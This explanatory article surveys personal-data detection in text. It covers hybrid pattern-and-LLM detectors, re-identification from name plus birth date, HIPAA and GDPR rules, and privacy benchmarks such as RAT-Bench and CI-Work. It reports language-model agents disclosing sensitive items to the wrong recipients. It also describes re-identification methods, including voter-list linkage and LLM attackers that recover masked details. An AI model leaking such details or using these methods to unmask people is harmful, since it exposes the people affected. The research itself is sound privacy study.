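The first stage uses patterns to find structured items. Some patterns apply in any country, such as the one for IP addresses, and others are specific to one country, such as those for Indian and Belgian identity numbers. Meanwhile, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the whole text and lists names, addresses, usernames and passwords.

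Many numbers fit several patterns, so the first stage may give one string two or three labels. In the second stage, RECAP sends GPT-4o the text, the position of the string and the candidate labels, and GPT-4o picks the label that best fits the context.

In the third stage, RECAP removes some of the marks. Suppose the text contains "24 Lincoln Avenue, NY", and the pattern for ages has marked "24" while GPT-4o has marked the whole address. A fixed rule deletes any mark that lies wholly inside a longer one and has a lower priority, so it deletes the age mark and keeps the address. If "24" stands alone, RECAP sends GPT-4o the sentence with its two neighbouring sentences and asks whether the number is plausible as an age. The number should pass in "She turned 24 in May" but not in "We ordered 24 chairs". RECAP checks card security codes, which are also short numbers, in the same way.

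| System | Precision | Recall | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.795 | 0.437 | 0.558 |
| RECAP, first stage | 0.516 | 0.522 | 0.511 |
| RECAP, second stage | 0.584 | 0.601 | 0.585 |
| RECAP, third stage | 0.729 | 0.605 | 0.657 |

The scores are averages over the 13 locales, weighted by size, and the gains vary considerably across locales. After the first stage, RECAP has a lower F1 than GPT-4o alone. The patterns find more personal data, but they also mark so many other numbers that precision falls by more than a third. The third stage recovers most of the lost precision and leaves recall almost unchanged.

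The improvement at the second stage is harder to explain, because that stage only chooses between labels, yet recall rises by eight points on what Rajgarhia and colleagues describe as a test of spans, not labels. The test is also fairly small, with 45 to about 150 texts per locale, and its personal data is invented. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model would probably do better both alone and within RECAP. Even so, a final recall of 0.605 means the system failed to mark about four items in ten with exactly the right boundaries.

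### Language models as auditors of labels

Language models can also check the existing labels in a dataset. When OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on PII-Masking-300k, many of the apparent false alarms looked like real personal data that was unlabeled in the dataset. OpenAI gave each disputed span, with its full context, to GPT-5.4 set to a high level of reasoning. The model could mark a label as missing or leave the case undecided. It found about 10,000 missing labels in 8,000 texts. Human reviewers checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with every one.

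That is strong evidence, within limits. If 3% of the decisions were wrong, a random sample of 100 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty:

$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$$

A perfect score on 100 decisions is therefore compatible with up to about 300 mistakes among the 10,000. The reviewers marked whether they agreed with the model's decisions instead of labelling the spans from scratch, which may have made agreement more likely.

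OpenAI then asked the model about spans that the dataset had labelled but Privacy Filter had not marked. The human reviewers agreed with the model only 85% of the time, so OpenAI kept those labels. In a detector, wrongly removing a mark is riskier than wrongly adding one, because it exposes somebody's details instead of hiding a harmless word. RECAP's third stage relies on GPT-4o to decide which marks to remove.

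Language models also differ in which labels they accept. GPT-5 Mini, applying the written rules in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, removed many labels from another ai4privacy dataset because the context didn't support them. For example, the dataset labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, though the sentence doesn't mention a passport. Two newer models reviewed a sample of the removed labels in five categories and supported the removal in 68% and 72% of cases. In one case where both rejected the removal, the number had the format of a Swiss social security number, which GPT-5 Mini had not treated as enough evidence.

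### Cost, delay and disclosure

The most practical objections to LLM detectors are cost and delay. Reasoning models add to both because they generate a lot of text before answering. In Štulc and Drchal's tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b averaged 207 reasoning tokens per text at its low setting and 1,290 at its medium setting. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (Graehl, 2026) compared a trained tagger with downloadable language models that fit on one large graphics card. The language models were roughly 30 to 1,100 times slower and also less accurate, although the tagger had the advantage of being trained on the entity types in the test.

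A second objection is that an organisation using an outside model to look for personal data has to send that data to another company. Zhou and colleagues sent their requests through a university gateway that keeps no copy of the text, but the text still has to reach whoever runs the model. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026), a study of personal data exposed through links in text messages, avoided this by running gpt-oss-120b locally. The model searched for 66 types of personal data, which would otherwise have needed 66 sets of handmade rules, and people checked the results. Running a model locally doesn't remove the cost or the delay, however.

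Rajgarhia and colleagues also report that GPT-4o, used alone, formatted its answers inconsistently and returned entities outside the list of types. Software that forces the output into a fixed structure mostly solves the formatting problem. In Štulc and Drchal's tests, it cut the share of unusable answers from 0.54% to 0.01%. But 9.2% of the returned items still could not be found in the text, slightly more than without the software.

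Invented items do little harm when the purpose is masking. If the model returns a phone number that isn't in the text, the program finds no match and masks nothing. But the program can't distinguish an invented string from an altered copy of a real one, and if it ignores an altered copy, the real data stays in the text unmasked.

Hybrid systems are a common response to these objections, but different systems address different ones. RECAP improves accuracy, but it still sends the whole text to GPT-4o and then makes further requests about conflicting labels and short numbers. To save money, a system has to run a small detector on everything and send only the doubtful passages to a large model. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* proposes its own small detector for this first step. The weakness is that the large model never receives passages in which the small detector finds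 nothing.

### Large models as teachers

A better way to avoid the cost of running a large model is to use it only to prepare training data. OpenAI did this for some of Privacy Filter's training text. Zaratiana and colleagues did it for all of theirs in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, using GPT-5 Mini to relabel 1.12 million examples from 77 public datasets. The resulting tagger has 141 million parameters and processes about 60 texts a second on one graphics card, ten times as many as Privacy Filter. When each detector was set to raise a false alarm for a given type in at most one real conversation in a thousand, the tagger had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons. It also had the highest recall in 9 of the 14 under the test datasets' original labels, which is better evidence because GPT-5 Mini, which labelled the tagger's training data, did not produce them.

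Labelling text with a language model has become cheap. Graehl estimates that labelling one batch of 49,812 texts at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna would cost about $53, or about a tenth of a cent per text. The tagger trained on this batch and other data reached an F1 of 0.882 on human-labelled text in seven languages, compared with 0.691 for GLiNER2-PII and 0.614 for Presidio.

That tagger was also trained on datasets with human labels. Adding them raised F1 by ten points on the human-labelled tests but made almost no difference on text that language models had labelled. Some of the gain may come from learning patterns specific to individual datasets. But a developer who trained and tested only on machine-made labels would not have noticed that anything was missing.

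The fixed-list approach and the language-model approach have now largely merged. GLiNER takes the names of types as input, much as a prompt does, and small taggers learn from definitions that a large model has applied. Most prompts for LLM detectors contain a fixed list and restrict the model to it. The main remaining difference is that the large model reads every document in an LLM detector, but only the training data for a tagger. A new definition therefore takes effect immediately in an LLM detector, while a tagger needs new labels and retraining. Both output a list of separate items, and Marta's date of birth gets the same label whether or not her name is next to it.

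## Why a name with a date of birth is more sensitive than either alone

Thousands of people share any given birth date, and thousands can share a name, but a text that gives both may fit only one person. This is the main argument for judging the details in a text together rather than separately. For example, if a filter misses Marta Oyelaran's date of birth, the harm depends on whether it also misses her name.

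### How many people fit

The United States has about 340 million people. Suppose that they are all under 80 and that equal numbers were born on every date. There are then 80 × 365 = 29,200 possible birth dates, and each one belongs to about 11,600 people:

$$\frac{340{,}000{,}000}{29{,}200} \approx 11{,}600$$

Now take a full name that one person in 10,000 has, which is 34,000 people. If the name is equally common among people born on every date, so that name and date are independent, the number of people with both is

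$$340{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{29{,}200} \approx 1.2$$

The date leaves 11,600 candidates and the name leaves 34,000, but together they leave about one.

Privacy researchers often do this calculation in bits. One bit of information halves the number of candidates, so a detail that one person in *N* shares is worth log₂ *N* bits. Picking one person out of 340 million takes 28.3 bits, and the name and date together provide almost exactly that:

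$$\log_2 29{,}200 + \log_2 10{,}000 \approx 14.8 + 13.3 = 28.1$$

Bits are a convenient measure because the values for independent details add up. A person's sex provides one bit by itself but adds almost nothing to a first name, because most first names already reveal it.

The figure of "about one" is an average. If we already know that one woman has this name and birth date, each of the other 33,999 people with her name has a 1 in 29,200 chance of sharing the date. The chance that she is the only match is about 31%, but the chance that fewer than five people match, including her, is about 97%.

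How common the name is changes the answer a great deal:

| Share of people with the name | People with the name | Average number of others with the same birth date | Chance that nobody else fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 340,000 | 11.6 | Below 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 34,000 | 1.2 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3,400 | 0.12 | 89% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 340 | 0.01 | 99% |

The top row is realistic for a first name alone, such as "Maria, born 14 March 1987". Full names in the United States are rarely that common. Smith is the most common surname, and fewer than one American in a hundred has it. If one Smith in a hundred has a particular first name, about one American in 12,000 has that full name. Most full names are much rarer. Hayes (2014) mentions sharing a name with dozens of people. If 60 people had the name, the chance that any of the other 59 had the same date of birth as Hayes would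 be about 0.2%.

How much a date of birth narrows a search depends on the year and the name. There are fewer Americans aged 79 than aged 39, so an early birth date leaves fewer candidates. First names also go in and out of fashion. Jennifer was very popular in the early 1970s and rare in the 1930s, so a birth date in 1974 narrows the search for a Jennifer much less than a birth date does on average.

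### ZIP code, birth date and sex

A combination of details can single someone out even without a name. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) used the 1990 US census to estimate that the combination of ZIP code, birth date and sex was likely to be unique for 87% of Americans. These three details often remained in hospital data after the names had been removed. The estimate fell to 53% with town instead of ZIP code, and to 18% with county.

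To put a name to a unique record, someone needs another list that contains the same details along with names. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. The list gave every voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex, so anyone could match it against the hospital data. *How unique am I?*, a page from Sweeney's AboutMyInfo project, describes how this method led to the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts.

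The 87% figure is famous, but it may be too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, estimated 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle took the census counts of men and women of each age in every ZIP code and assumed that births were spread evenly over the year. If *n* women of the same age live in one ZIP code, the share of them with a birthday to themselves is then

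$$\left(\frac{364}{365}\right)^{n-1}$$

With 160 women, for example, it is about 65%. Golle could not explain the gap between the two studies because Sweeney's paper gave too little detail about the method. One possible cause is that the full 1990 census could not be searched by ZIP code, and the smaller searchable sample gave ages only in five-year bands.

A simple calculation supports the lower figure. Cook, in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, puts the three details at 29.7 bits, more than the 28.3 needed to pick out one American. This still isn't enough to identify everyone, because 29.7 bits is about 870 million combinations, and if 340 million people fell into them at random, only about two thirds would have one to themselves. Another calculation on Cook's website, based on an average ZIP code of 25,000 people, gives 64%.

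How exact the birth date is matters more than which study is right. Golle calculated the share of Americans who are unique by sex, location and three versions of the birth date:

| Birth date given as | With ZIP code | With county |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Month and year | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Full date | 63.3% | 14.8% |

A filter that shortened "14 March 1987" to "1987" would remove most of the risk and still give the reader a rough age. This works less well for older people, because fewer people in the same area were born in the same year.

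People whose details are not unique may still be easy to find. Golle found that 43.6% of the population were in a group of five or fewer people with the same full birth date, sex and county.

Even a unique combination identifies someone only if a list with names also contains it. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reports on a later test by Sweeney with volunteers who had published their DNA data without their names. About 579 of them had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex, and Sweeney's team could name 241, or 42%. Of those names, 97% matched the project's own records, counting nicknames as matches. The Future of Privacy Forum, an industry-backed think tank, called Sweeney's work important in *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* but did not accept it as an indictment of de-identification. Golle's table partly supports that reply, since the volunteers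 had published full birth dates and five-digit ZIP codes.

### Names and birth dates as proof of identity

The pair is also sensitive because organisations use it to check who somebody is. Clinics, pharmacies, banks and phone companies commonly ask callers for their full name and date of birth, often with an address. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, requires staff to check at least two identifiers before they treat a patient, and name and birth date are the usual choice. The check also appears in one of the invented conversations that Krčo and colleagues generated for their benchmark, RAT-Bench, where a doctor asks a patient to confirm a name, birth date, sex, marital status and address before the appointment begins.

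In such a check, the name works like a username and the birth date like a password, though a weak one, because family, friends and old classmates know it and nobody can change it after a leak. A stranger who rang Marta's clinic knowing only her name would fail the check, and one who knew only the date would not know whom to impersonate. With both, the stranger might learn when her next appointment is or change the phone number on her file. Careful organisations ask for more than these two details, but some do not.

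The risk of impersonation doesn't depend on how rare the name is in the whole country, because an impostor only has to match one record at one organisation. In a clinic with 10,000 patients, a name that one person in 10,000 has will match one patient on average. Even if only one Marta Oyelaran exists, so that her name alone identifies her, her birth date still helps somebody pose as her.

### How the law treats combinations

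US health privacy law limits combinations by having details removed or blurred until few combinations are left. Under the Privacy Rule of HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, a hospital can treat records as de-identified if it removes 18 kinds of identifier. These include names and every part of a date except the year, if the date relates directly to a person, such as the date of a birth, admission, discharge or death. The hospital must put all ages over 89 into a single group. It can keep the first three digits of a ZIP code only if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. According to Golle, Sweeney's research influenced the American standards for health data.

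Under HIPAA, a hospital can de-identify patient records by removing a fixed list of 18 identifiers, as long as it knows of no way to identify a patient from what is left. Alternatively, it can keep some of the listed details if a statistical expert finds that the risk of identification is very small.

California's data breach law defines sensitive information as a person's surname and first name or initial, combined with an item from a list that includes Social Security numbers, driving licence numbers and medical information. A company has to notify people if an intruder gets this combination unencrypted. Date of birth is not on California's list, but Washington and North Dakota include it in theirs, so a company whose file of names and birth dates is stolen might have to notify its customers in Seattle but not those in Los Angeles.

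European law has no such list. Data is personal if anyone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, which leaves open whose means count. The EU's Court of Justice considered this question in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The SRB could link the codes to the names, but Deloitte did not have access to the information needed to do so. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte might receive their data.

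The court ruled that data with codes in place of names is not always personal data for everyone. For a recipient like Deloitte, it depends on whether the recipient could reasonably identify the people. But the comments were personal data for the SRB, which had to judge from its own position, when it collected the data, what to tell people. By the same reasoning, a clinic's list of birth dates and diagnoses could be personal data for the clinic, which can look up the patients, but not for an outsider who cannot.

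The European Commission proposed writing a version of this relative test into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, its package of changes to EU data law. The member states have opposed this since February 2026, according to White. Their compromise text from May leaves the test out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The EU's data protection authorities also objected, arguing that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", as quoted by IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. The position the member states agreed in October leaves the definition unchanged and, as White reported, adds standards for replacing names with codes. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations on the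 final text can begin only then. As of December 2026, the existing definition therefore still applies, as the court interpreted it.

### Measuring what masked text still reveals

RAT-Bench, released in February 2026, turns the legal idea of identifiability into a score for anonymisation tools. Krčo and colleagues built and ran the test in five steps:

1. They took a real but nameless person from US census data, with up to nine indirect identifiers: state, sex, birth date, race, marital status, education, employment status, occupation and citizenship. The census gives only an age, so they invented the day and month of birth.
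2. They picked five of the nine at random and added one invented direct identifier, such as a name, phone number or address.
3. GPT-4.1 wrote a conversation that revealed all six details. The setting was a medical appointment, a chat with an AI assistant or a meeting.
4. An anonymisation tool masked the conversation.
5. GPT-4.1, now acting as an attacker, read the masked version and guessed the missing details.

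The attack succeeds if the attacker recovers the direct identifier. Otherwise, a statistical model of the US population uses the indirect identifiers that the attacker guessed correctly to estimate the chance that a person who matches them is the right one. The attack also succeeds if that chance is above 0.2, which roughly means that fewer than five people match.

The threshold comes from *k*-anonymity, which requires every person in a dataset to be indistinguishable from at least *k* − 1 others. The UK's standard for health data sets *k* at 5. OCHA, the United Nations' humanitarian office, accepts a risk of at most 5%, which corresponds to a group of 20. RAT-Bench is lenient to the tools by OCHA's standard.

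The English test uses 100 profiles and three levels of difficulty. A phone number might appear in its usual form ("easy") or in pieces, such as "305 euhm 555 0198" ("hard"). Indirect identifiers can be implied, as when someone from California mentions taking BART, San Francisco's regional railway, to work. The table shows the share of people the attacker re-identified.

| Tool | Easy | Hard | Implied |
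|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with a prompt from Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Textwash | 39% | 55% | 32% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| GLiNER | 67% | 71% | 28% |
| **Average of all 12 tools** | **44%** | **69%** | **28%** |

The attacker identified only 32% of the people whose details were implied even before masking, so the average tool prevented very little despite the low figures. After masking with UniNER, the attacker identified 37%, which is worse than with no masking, but differences of a few points are expected by chance with 100 profiles.

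When personal details were easy to detect, the tools usually caught direct identifiers such as names, so most of the remaining risk came from indirect ones such as birth dates. In one conversation, a boy gave his birth date right after his name: "My name is Lucas, and my birthday is 2 August 2017". The language model Llama masked his name, street, town and ZIP code, but left his birth date and state. When details were hard to detect, pattern matching and trained taggers also missed many direct identifiers.

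Azure's figures for explicit details are low partly because it over-redacted, masking generic words such as "patient" and "two weeks". In one transcript, it also turned "honestly" into "h\*\*\*stly" and "None for me" into "N\*\*\* for me". A program seems to have marked the word "one" as a number and then replaced those three letters wherever they occurred. If so, the fault may lie in the replacement step rather than in Azure's detector.

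Longer texts are riskier because they contain more details. When each text contained one easy direct identifier, the tools missed between 1% and 33% of these identifiers. With five per text, the attacker re-identified 94% of people after the weakest tool, which randomly swaps words for similar ones, had processed the text. Indirect identifiers can also identify people in combination. When texts contained nine easy indirect identifiers and no direct ones, the attacker re-identified 60% of people after Presidio had masked the text. With nine hard ones, the attacker re-identified more than 60% of people whichever tool in that comparison was used.

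These percentages describe people who are unusually easy to find. Krčo and colleagues included only profiles whose five indirect identifiers gave at least a 90% chance of picking the right person, so a random patient would be safer. GPT-4.1 is an old model, though, and a newer one might guess better. Krčo and colleagues tried later models, but GPT-5, for instance, often refused to guess.

The benchmark also can't show how much more sensitive a name with a birth date is than a name alone. It scores any recovered name as a complete identification, even one that thousands of people share, so adding the birth date can't raise the score.

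### When the tool knows what to look for

A language model protects people better when its prompt lists the kinds of detail to remove. The instruction in Anthropic's prompt is to remove "all personally identifying information", with only names, phone numbers and addresses as examples. Krčo and colleagues added a list of all 15 kinds of detail in the benchmark and tested the new prompt on 50 texts. Re-identification fell from 30% to 14% for easy details and from 56% to 42% for hard ones.

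They also tested an iterative method, in which one model tries to guess a person's details from the text, another rewrites the passages that gave them away, and the process repeats. It needs a list of the details to protect, and the results depend heavily on that list:

| List given to the iterative method | Easy | Hard | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact 15 kinds of detail in the benchmark | 2% | 18% | 18% |
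| The same 15 and ten others | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Five of the 15, chosen at random | 44% | 64% | 22% |
| Presidio's general list | 56% | 84% | 26% |

With Presidio's list, the method did worse than Presidio itself, which costs far less to run. Another reason the 2% is a best case is that GPT-4.1 did the rewriting, gave the feedback and carried out the final attack, so the method could adjust its rewrites to the same model that was used to test them.

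Judging details together therefore still requires a list of details that could help to identify a person. Somebody has to decide what goes on it, and in real text that may include a hobby, an injury or an unusual career.

Attackers don't need such a list, because they can follow whatever details they find. *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) found that language models with web search could often name the people behind interview transcripts even after Presidio had masked the names and places. Some models could name a minority of the people without searching, using what they had learned in training. The interviews were synthetic and based on people who had put a lot about themselves online, so the results don't show how easy it would be to find an average person. But the paper's conclusion that protection has to target combinations of details as well as named items fits RAT-Bench's results.

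### What a filter would have to know

RAT-Bench can calculate risk because its designers know everything about each invented case. A filter that checks a real answer knows much less.

A detector first has to work out which details belong to the same person. This is easy in "Marta Oyelaran, date of birth 14 March 1987", but harder in a long conversation that mentions Marta by name at the start and "her birthday" two pages later, after discussing her mother and her daughter. A date of birth can also be split up. RAT-Bench's instructions for implied birth dates suggest giving the person's age in one place and the day and month in another. A detector that looks for complete dates would miss both parts.

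The filter also needs a reference population. If the reader knows only that Marta lives in the United Kingdom, there are nearly 70 million candidates. If the text comes from a clinic that serves a town of 25,000 people, identifying her takes only 14.6 bits of information. A birth date provides 14.8 bits, so it could be enough without a name. RAT-Bench always compares people with the whole US population, which would understate the risk if the attacker already knew the town or the employer.

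Most details have no count to use in the calculation. The census records how many people are divorced or work as database administrators, but not how many broke a wrist while rowing. A language model could guess how rare that is, but the filter would then depend on the guess.

The hardest thing to determine when detecting personal data is what the reader already knows. The sentence "A patient born on 14 March 1987 has asked about fertility treatment" contains no name, and for most readers it fits about 11,600 people in a country the size of the United States. But if the patient is Marta, a colleague who remembers her birthday and knows which clinic she uses would recognise her immediately. The reader may also have kept last week's answer, which gave her name, while the filter checks only the current one.

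### A rule for names and birth dates

A filter doesn't need a full calculation of risk to treat this one pair differently. A simple rule might work as follows:

1. Mark names and birth dates, using a detector with a separate label for dates of birth.
2. For each birth date, decide whose it is. A language model can do this, or a program can take the nearest name in the same sentence.
3. If a full name and a full birth date belong to the same living, private person, cut the date down to the year or send the answer to a human reviewer.
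4. If only one of them is present, apply the filter's normal settings.

This would catch the answer about Marta and leave alone a sentence that gives only a birth date. It would also cause less over-redaction than masking every date. But it is easy to find sentences that defeat it:

| Text | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| "Marta Oyelaran turned 39 today." | There is no birth date to mark, but anyone who knows when the message was written can work it out. |
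| "Ines, Marta Oyelaran's sister, was born on 14 March 1990." | The nearest name is Marta's, so a simple program assigns the date to the wrong sister. |
| "She was born on 14 March 1987." | The user's question contained Marta's name, and the filter checks only the answer. |
| "The clinic's only midwife was born on 14 March 1987." | There is no name, but the job identifies her. |
| "Dr Oyelaran founded the practice. He was born on 2 May 1921." | The filter can't tell whether he is still alive. |

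Some of these problems can be partly fixed. The filter could check the user's question along with the answer, and it could treat "turned 39 today" as a birth date. It would also have to mask identity numbers in countries where they contain the holder's birth date. The midwife is harder to protect, because a rule that covered her would need to recognise every phrase that can stand in for a name.

The rule also applies regardless of who is asking. A nurse has to check Marta's full name and date of birth before giving her an injection, and a filter that reduced the date to 1987 would interfere with that check.

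## Why the recipient and the purpose matter

Marta Oyelaran's nurse needs her date of birth, but a stranger who rings the clinic should not get it. The text is identical in both cases, so a filter can't distinguish them by looking for listed types of personal data or by working out how many people fit the details. It has to account for who will receive the information and why.

### Contextual integrity

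In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out a theory of privacy called contextual integrity. Under this theory, privacy means that information flows in line with the norms of its setting, such as a hospital, a school or a workplace, not that it stays secret. A patient who tells a paramedic about a heart condition loses no privacy, because both expect the paramedic to use the information for treatment and keep it confidential.

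The theory describes each flow of information with five parameters:

- the sender, who passes the information on;
- the recipient, who gets it;
- the subject, whom it is about;
- the type of information, such as a diagnosis or a salary;
- the transmission principle, which is the condition under which it passes, such as in confidence, with consent or for a medical check-up.

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) points out that changing any one of the five parameters of contextual integrity can change what people expect. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue that leaving one out makes the result inconclusive.

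Suppose that Marta has epilepsy and her doctor's surgery passes on the diagnosis. The sender, subject and type of information stay the same throughout this table:

| Recipient | Condition | Fits the usual norms? |
|---|---|---|
| A specialist | In confidence, to plan her treatment | Yes |
| A specialist | Out of curiosity, because they are neighbours | No |
| Her employer | Without asking her | No |
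| Her employer | At her request, to explain why she can't drive the van | Yes |
| A journalist | Without asking her | No |
| A journalist | With her consent, for an article about epilepsy | Yes |

A detector would return the same marks for all six rows. A filter that masked the diagnosis every time would have perfect precision and recall, but masking would be wrong in three of the six cases. A correct mark shows that a piece of text is personal data, but not that anyone should withhold it.

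An established norm can also be bad, so people have to judge the norms that a filter applies. According to *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025), privacy norms are legitimate if they support the purposes and values of their setting. If it became normal for employers to read medical records, patients might stop telling doctors the truth, which would defeat the purpose of medicine.

### Private homes and official residences

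A nurse's home address and the address of a governor's official residence can look alike, but hiding the nurse's address protects the nurse, while the governor's is probably public already. Privacy Filter's address label covers only addresses associated with a private person, so the filter should ignore the governor's. The variant that OpenAI trained for its own use labels the two kinds of address separately, so software can treat them differently. OpenAI (2025) said that an earlier filter, which it used to clean training data, could distinguish an official business address from a private individual's contact details.

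The model card gives no accuracy figures for the two-label variant. It also warns that the released filter may mask public organisations and places when the surrounding text is ambiguous.

Splitting addresses into public and private works better when the recipient is the general public, as with a news article or a model's training text, than when it is one person. An ambulance crew, for example, needs Marta's private address. Although the governor's address is public, a message that the governor's daughter will be alone there until six should not go to a stranger. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object to public/private splits in general, because these splits base protection on the type of information rather than on the whole information flow.

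### Testing whether models share the right details

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) presents ConfAIde, an early test of language models based on this theory. The test has four levels. At the first, the model judges only how sensitive a type of information is. The second also specifies who collects the information and why. In the third, someone who has promised to keep a secret meets a person who would benefit from hearing it. GPT-4's answers correlated with people's at 0.8 on the first level and 0.1 on the third.

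At the fourth level, the model writes up a meeting. In one transcript, colleagues discuss Kate's health problems before she arrives, and also mention that the project has only 10K of funding left. The notes for everyone should include the funding and leave out Kate's health. Kate knows about her own health, but not that her colleagues were discussing it. GPT-4 revealed information of this kind 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%, even though they were instructed to protect privacy. The test used only 20 transcripts, and both models are now very old.

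*PII-Bench*, which is unrelated to Jha's similarly named PIIBench, focuses on purpose, meaning which personal details a model needs to answer a query. For example, judging whether someone would suit a senior research job requires their education and work history but not their phone number. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2026) created 2,842 samples, each with a description of one or more people, a query and an answer key. They chose the relevant details first and then had a language model write a query that depends on them. On average, a description contains 13 personal details, and the query needs about two.

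The table gives F1 scores on descriptions of one person.

| Task | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find all the personal details | 0.893 | 0.972 |
| Pick out the ones the query needs | 0.627 | 0.951 |
| Pick them from a list of candidates | 0.842 | not tested |

GPT-4o was much worse at judging relevance than at finding personal data. But its score rose by more than 20 points when the prompt listed the candidates, so a good part of the problem was probably extracting the right strings. On the 200 hardest texts, the best prompt without such a list scored only 0.46, while people scored 0.90. Shen and colleagues ran these tests in early 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

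They also found that masking every personal detail reduced the usefulness of GPT-4o's answers from 1.00 to 0.52. When they masked only the details that the query didn't need, usefulness was 0.89, and 83% of the details were still hidden. This is a strong argument for taking the purpose into account.

However, needing a detail doesn't give someone a right to it. If a recruiter asks whether an applicant is likely to take parental leave, the answer depends on her family plans, so PII-Bench's rule would leave those plans visible. A test of contextual integrity also has to cover whether the recruiter should know about them.

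### CI-Work: agents in the office

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) takes the recipient into account when it tests language models as office agents, which search an employee's emails, chats and files and then write a message to someone. Its 125 invented tasks are divided equally between messages to superiors, subordinates, peers, people elsewhere in the organisation and outsiders. In each task, the search can turn up four items the recipient needs and four the recipient should not get. For example, a message to the other side in a negotiation should not reveal the price at which the company would walk away.

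A violation is a message that discloses at least one of the four sensitive items. The table shows five of the nine models.

| Model | Violations | Sensitive items disclosed | Needed items included |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 8.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 31.1% | 14.6% | 96.2% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest violation rate of the nine models, but it also left out nearly half of what the recipient needed. Models that passed on more of the needed items also tended to disclose more of the sensitive ones.

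The agents' violation rates varied with the recipient. GPT-5 committed violations in 36% of messages to superiors and 24% of messages to subordinates. Pressure from the user also mattered. GPT-5's violation rate nearly doubled when the user listed sources for it to draw on without first checking them for sensitive material. A prompt that told GPT-5 to consider the sender, the recipient and each item before writing reduced its violation rate from 27.8% to 22.1%, but also reduced the share of needed items it included from 93% to 85%.

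These rates depend on the office norms assumed in the benchmark. GPT-5.2 generated the items and judged the messages, and human reviewers agreed with its labels in 82.5% to 95% of cases, so some violations are open to dispute. Many of the sensitive items are contracts, budgets and other business secrets, not personal data. CI-Work is therefore better evidence of how well agents match information to recipients than of how often they leak personal details. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, found a similar pattern in simulated conversations, where language models gave information to people entitled to it but also to people who weren't.

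### Unwritten norms and missing context

One objection to basing software on contextual integrity is that most norms are unwritten. Developers often use the law instead, but Shvartzshnaider and Duddu point out that photographing someone on a train can be legal and still violate their privacy. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, looked at 11 tools that protect what users type into chatbots and found that all were for general use. They argue that no single filter can suit every setting, and that a filter presented as doing so will mislead people. An imperfect filter may still be better than none, but they reply that users who trust it may share more than they otherwise would. That risk is smaller if the filter's makers are open about what it misses.

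People also disagree about norms. Marta might want her whole team to know about her epilepsy so they can help if she has a seizure, while a colleague with the same condition might tell nobody. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025) notes that people may object to a disclosure that general norms allow. The human raters in *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (2024) disagreed about what an AI assistant should share, much as annotators disagree about which details are sensitive.

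The most serious objection to an output filter is that it usually receives only the text. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* argues that neither a human nor a computer can make judgments about privacy from the words of a conversation alone, because those judgments need information from outside it. A more capable detector wouldn't solve this, because the sentence "Marta Oyelaran has epilepsy" doesn't show who is about to read it.

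The obvious remedy is to supply the missing facts. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, put a gate between a language model and an organisation's documents. For each document, the gate checks six things:

- the role of the person asking;
- the setting in which they hold that role;
- which people they are responsible for;
- which roles may receive the document;
- how sensitive it is;
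- whom it is about.

A doctor can open Marta's chart only if doctors may see that kind of document and Marta is one of that doctor's patients. The program that controls access ignores the wording of the request, so typing "I'm her doctor" has no effect. In a test with 24 invented people and 105 clinic documents, the program made the right decision for all 2,520 pairs of person and document. This shows that it applies its rules correctly, but the test did not assess whether the rules are good.

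Thornton and colleagues also had language models write the labels that the gate reads. The models gave 78–86% of documents the right sensitivity level, but one got the list of permitted roles right for only 23%. In a separate test on 214 disclosures from court cases about US health privacy law, the most accurate set-up judged 87.8% correctly but allowed 11 of the 20 that the law prohibits. Thornton and colleagues conclude that language models can describe what a document contains, but that accountable people should decide who receives it.

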